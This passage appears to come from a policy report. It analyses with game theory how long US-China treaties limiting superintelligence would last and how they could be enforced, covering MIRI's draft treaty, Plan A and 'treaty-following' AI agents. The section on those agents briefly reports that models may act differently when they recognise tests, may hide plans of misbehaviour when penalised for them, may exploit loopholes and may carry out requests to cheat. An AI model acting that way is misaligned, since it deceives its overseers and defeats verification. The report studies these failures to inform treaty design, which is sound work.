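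We can't tell from past treaties whether 48% is about right. The 1922 naval limits lasted about 13 years and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty about 30. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for a little over 2 years after its limits took effect, and New START ran for 12 before Russia suspended it. That is four failures in about 57 years, or 7% a year, which implies roughly a 50% chance of failure within ten years. This is close to the project's figure, but only because all four cases are failures. If we add the Antarctic and Seabed treaties, which have lasted about 120 years between them without collapsing, the ten-year chance falls to about 20%. Anyone estimating how long an AI treaty will last has to decide which past treaties it resembles, and that choice can more than double the estimated chance of failure.

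An AI deal that limited something both governments badly wanted would resemble the naval treaties and New START more than a ban on weapons on the ocean floor. A figure near 50% is therefore plausible, though the evidence could not distinguish it from 35% or 65%. The estimate also combines two outcomes, a treaty being seriously impaired and its limits failing. New START was seriously impaired in 2023, but its limits seem to have held, at least roughly, for three more years.

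The figure also applies only if governments adopt the plan. Friedman says individual authors put the chance of that at 3% to 15%, while 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

The timing of the deal's failure would matter as much as whether it failed. If it collapsed in the second year, the countries would be little closer to superintelligence than when they signed. Forethought warns that by the eighth year, many more companies and countries would have enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion. A state that left could also gain a large advantage almost at once by using the software techniques that the deal had banned. Six months' notice gave Russia plenty of time to adjust to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but if Plan A ended, the race that followed could take less than six months.

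## How far can one factor make up for another?

Fear can fade, inspectors can lose access, and a new leader may not feel bound by an old leader's word. Whether an agreement survives such a loss depends on how much the other factors can make up for it. We can estimate this roughly with the payoffs from Gan's model of a pause, which are 2.5 for mutual restraint (C), 3.2 for cheating that the rival doesn't answer in time (T) and 1.0 for a race (R).

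Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach in time and responds by racing. As before, h is the honour lost through any breach, and r is the reputation lost only if the breach becomes known. A cheat can expect (1 − q)T + q(R − r) − h, so complying is at least as good if

q ≥ (T − C − h) / (T − R + r).

Fear of catastrophe lowers T. Gan values survival with full strategic control at 5 and sets the cost of development at 0.8, so T = (1 − p) × 5 − 0.8, where p is the believed risk of catastrophe if one state advances alone. In Gan's example, p is 20%.

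| What the would-be cheat faces | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs alone | 32% |
| Honour cost of 0.35 | 16% |
| Honour cost of 0.7 | None |
| Reputation cost of 0.7 | 24% |
| Believed risk of 30% | 12% |
| Believed risk of 34% | None |
| Believed risk of 25%, honour cost of 0.2 and reputation cost of 0.3 | 11% |

Honour does more than reputation because a cheat loses it even if undetected. A loss of reputation would have to reach 2.2 to have the same effect as a 0.35 loss of honour, and no loss of reputation, however large, would have any effect without some chance of detection. A 0.35 loss of honour would also keep Gan's pause supportable until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, the same gain as halving the price of monitoring. But 0.35 is a large value, because survival without any strategic control is worth only 1 in Gan's units. A leader would have to value keeping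 a promise about a third as much as that.

A moderate increase in fear has a large effect, but only if the would-be cheat is afraid. Deterring a government that put p at 15% would take a 39% chance of detection. Inspections therefore have to be strong enough to deter the least frightened party, under the least frightened leader likely to take office while the treaty lasts. If negotiators assumed that a government believed the risk was 30% and settled for a 12% chance of detection, the treaty would stop deterring that government once a new leader put the risk back at 20%.

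Detection can't make up for a lack of retaliation. If the victim can't or won't retaliate, and exposure harms the cheat in no other way, the payoff from cheating is 3.2 whether or not anyone finds out. If exposure also brought a reputational loss of 0.7, that would deter cheating only if detection were certain. Honour and fear would still work, because neither depends on what the victim does.

### Why fear does more here than under a moving ceiling

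In the earlier example where risk rises smoothly with capability, greater fear lowered the ceiling and left the required chance of detection at 50%. Here, greater fear can remove the need for detection. The results differ because Gan's limit and prize stay fixed. A state either pauses or goes for full control, so it can't respond to greater danger by cheating a little less. Fear can therefore do more to protect a ban on superintelligence than to protect a ceiling on capability.

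The result in the smooth example also changes if the ceiling stays fixed. When the harm from catastrophe, L, is 2, the best ceiling is 0.5 and a cheat does best at 0.75. If L rises to 3 and the ceiling stays at 0.5, a cheat also does best at 0.5, so neither state is tempted to exceed the ceiling. But two states in an open race would now stop at 0.5 as well, so the treaty no longer restrains them. If they lower the ceiling to its new best level, one third, cheating becomes tempting again and the required chance of detection returns to 50%.

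Under Gan's payoffs, a treaty is still useful after fear has removed the temptation to cheat. If p is 40%, cheating while the rival complies is worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from complying too. But a state that complies while its rival races gets only 0.4, compared with 1.0 if it also races. It should therefore comply only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will. At that level of fear, inspectors are still useful, but more to reassure each state that its rival is complying than to deter cheating.

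### When fear weakens retaliation

In Gan's higher-risk simulation, the victim of a breach would rather wait than race. Gan values a catastrophe at zero. If it is valued below zero, the victim may prefer to wait even at the original risks. Suppose both governments value it at −4, and the risk is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Complying is then worth 2.1 and unanswered cheating 2.4, so each government is still tempted to cheat. But racing is worth −0.6 to the victim and waiting −0.2, so the victim would wait, and the cheat knows this.

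The same thing happens whenever the governments rate a catastrophe between 2 and 7 units worse than Gan does. Below 2, the victim is willing to race, and above 7, nobody wants to cheat. In between, the threat of a race deters nobody, even if cheating is certain to be detected, so a treaty that relies on fear and inspectors could become weaker as its members grow more afraid. In the example, an honour cost above 0.3 would deter cheating, and a threat to destroy the rival's data centres might too.

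### A ban backed by force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on that kind of threat in the draft treaty it published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades. A council would run the treaty, and its first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto.

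The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a system. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data. The upper limit is slightly below what leading models needed in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that limit.

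Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a group small enough to go unmonitored would need nearly two years to reach the upper limit.

The drafters also want to ban research that would make AI training much more efficient or AI chips more powerful. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors who started by watching groups of 16 chips would have to watch single chips within about two and a half years. Some advances are much larger than average, such as the transformer, a new design that equalled roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they work.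 The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

The penalties escalate from sanctions to sabotaging or bombing data centres, and the parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. A state would therefore gain much less by leaving than it would from an ordinary race, unlike a state leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

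The parties would have to join this agreement out of fear, and the drafters accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was frightened enough in mid-2025. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. That may be a good reason to sign, but it doesn't ensure compliance. In Gan's basic case, cheating alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, yet it is still the better choice unless the chance of detection is at least 32%. A government that considered extinction far worse than Gan does would be deterred by a lower chance of detection. After signature, compliance depends mostly on verification and the threat of force.

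The council's voting rule weakens both. Challenge inspections need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own suspicious site, and could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. To get around this, the drafters would let each country run its own intelligence effort, receive everything the treaty's technical body learns, and act on credible evidence without waiting for the council. In a serious dispute, one nuclear power might therefore have to bomb a data centre in another and trust it to keep its promise not to retaliate, which would be at least as tempting to break as the limits on training.

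Another objection is that existing chips would make a breakout too quick. The drafters acknowledge that if the parties destroyed those chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI, and hope good verification and the will to enforce the treaty will be enough.

Critics also say that countries outside the agreement would race ahead. MIRI replies that outsiders could not get the chips, because one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all the chips. Only countries that joined would get supervised access to the members' computing, and members would sanction or sabotage any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. This is a strong answer as long as the supply chain stays so narrow.

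MIRI is less convincing when it cites North Korea as an example of how to treat a state that seeks dangerous technology. It concedes in its draft treaty that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and a single failure would defeat a treaty against superintelligence. MIRI also accepts that members might abandon the limits and race if they were unsure they could stop an outsider. The agreement between Washington and Beijing could then collapse even though both had kept to it.

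### Plan A makes the agreement worth more

Plan A would let AI advance under supervision. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of top human experts. Both sides would declare their compute and train AI only in data centres that the other's auditors could inspect. Research would be open, and progress would come largely from adding compute, which the other side could destroy if necessary.

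The plan also tries to make compliance more rewarding. Companies could sell the supervised AI systems around the world, and the plan forecasts fast growth and cures for diseases. Citizens would receive a yearly payment, starting at $25,000 each in 2033. In the calculation, raising C from 2.5 to 2.8 lowers the required chance of detection from 32% to 18%, nearly as much as an honour cost of 0.35 does. This assumes that a country that cheats would lose the benefits even if it weren't caught. If it could keep them, T would also rise by 0.3 and the required chance would be 28%.

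Plan A relies mainly on verification and on each side's power to destroy the other's data centres. If the threat of destruction lowered R to −1.2, a party caught cheating would lose 4.4 instead of 2.2, and the required chance of detection would fall to 16%. But if the victim responded only half the time because of the damage to its own economy, the figure would return to 32%. Doubling a penalty doesn't strengthen deterrence if it also halves the chance that a government will impose it, which is Forethought's main reason for doubting the plan.

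*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem with the threat. Radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be the judgement of experts who are known to disagree. A government would therefore suspect that a rival might destroy its data centres for some unrelated reason. There is also no procedure for disputes, and the critic suspects that any rules that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

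A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better scheme. The team member argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement on the present even if governments had to deal with each dispute as it arose. That may be right, but the critic's point was that leaders would hesitate to sign because they would be exchanging an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival.

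The critic's other main worry is surveillance. Equipment that shows inspectors what data centres are doing could also let a government read what people ask their AI systems. The plan would fully exempt consumer use from record-keeping on only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The author answered that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that the alternatives would make abuse easier. Extra privacy would help win over voters, but it might also create more places to hide a secret project.

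### AI agents that refuse an order

A treaty could also restrain the AI systems that carry out a government's orders. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes building AI agents (systems that pursue goals on their own) that obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would look for treaty provisions it might break and compare their plausible readings. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if the chance was too high.

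Without such a design, AI agents could make treaties easier to break. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about going to prison, but a merely loyal agent would do none of these things. It might also break a treaty unprompted to help its government, which could then deny ordering the breach. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated a task to a machine, and machines carried out requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

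This is a problem for agreements that count on whistleblowers, as the MIRI draft does by offering them asylum. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 engineers, the chance that at least one of them does so is 87%. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 20 engineers remain, it is 18%. (The figures are invented and assume that people decide independently.)

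An agent that refuses in secret behaves much as a government with a strong sense of honour would, although the design involves no moral respect for the treaty or concern for reputation. But an honourable government loses something by breaking a promise, whereas a government whose agent merely refuses its orders still gets the 2.5 from complying and has lost nothing by trying. So refusals would not lower the 32% chance of detection needed to deter an attempt.

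Refusals would still prevent many breaches. At a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts would succeed. If agents refused four out of five orders to cheat, only 14% would succeed. Refusals would deter attempts as well only if a government lost something by getting around the agents. If it lost 0.35 by replacing them with agents that ignored the treaty, the required chance of detection would fall to 16%, as it does with a loss of honour of that size.

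The article argues that agents of this kind would need less intrusive inspection, because the limits would be built into the technology. But the other side would have to confirm that a government was using them and had not replaced them, which the article recognises as a new verification problem. Tests may not settle this, because AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers have also found that penalising a model for openly planning misbehaviour can teach it to hide the plan.

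Even a sincere agent might exploit a loophole, reasoning, for example, that treaties bind states and that it isn't a state. The parties could prevent that by naming the agents in the text. A harder problem is that governments would probably want agents to choose the most favourable reading they could defend, so American and Chinese agents might apply the same clause differently. A state could also plant false records online of how governments had applied the treaty, and agents might take these as guidance. The article suggests letting agents consult only authenticated records.

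To those who doubt how AI agents reason, the article replies that people can't read a judge's mind either. It argues that the parties could test the agents until they were satisfied with the results. It also calls the agents of its time too brittle for the task and proposes the idea for more capable ones. More capable agents would be better at reading treaties, but probably also better at recognising tests and at arguing for a convenient interpretation.

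This idea is particularly hard to apply to a limit on frontier AI. The article covers only agents that states deploy, but companies do most frontier training. According to the article, if a treaty banned agents from automating AI research inside a state's own networks, other countries might also take a long time to notice a breach. The proposal therefore can't replace inspection of data centres. It may work best for limits on what governments do with AI, because chip counts reveal very little about that.

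### The promises Washington and Beijing have already made

In 2026 the United States and China reached understandings on a dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and human involvement in military decisions. None of these relies on this machinery. The dialogue and the channel can probably survive without it because they require little of either country. Reciprocity may help, since a government that hides its own accidents can expect fewer warnings in return. The channel is most likely to fail when reporting an accident would expose a secret project.

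The military understanding is more tempting to break, because a weapon that doesn't wait for a person can react faster. It would also be very hard for outsiders to tell whether an officer had approved a particular strike. If q is close to zero, only honour and the fear of what such weapons might do are left in the formula. Software that prevents weapons from firing without human approval would be a natural first use for treaty-following AI, but each government would have to let the other check that its weapons ran the same version it had shown to inspectors.
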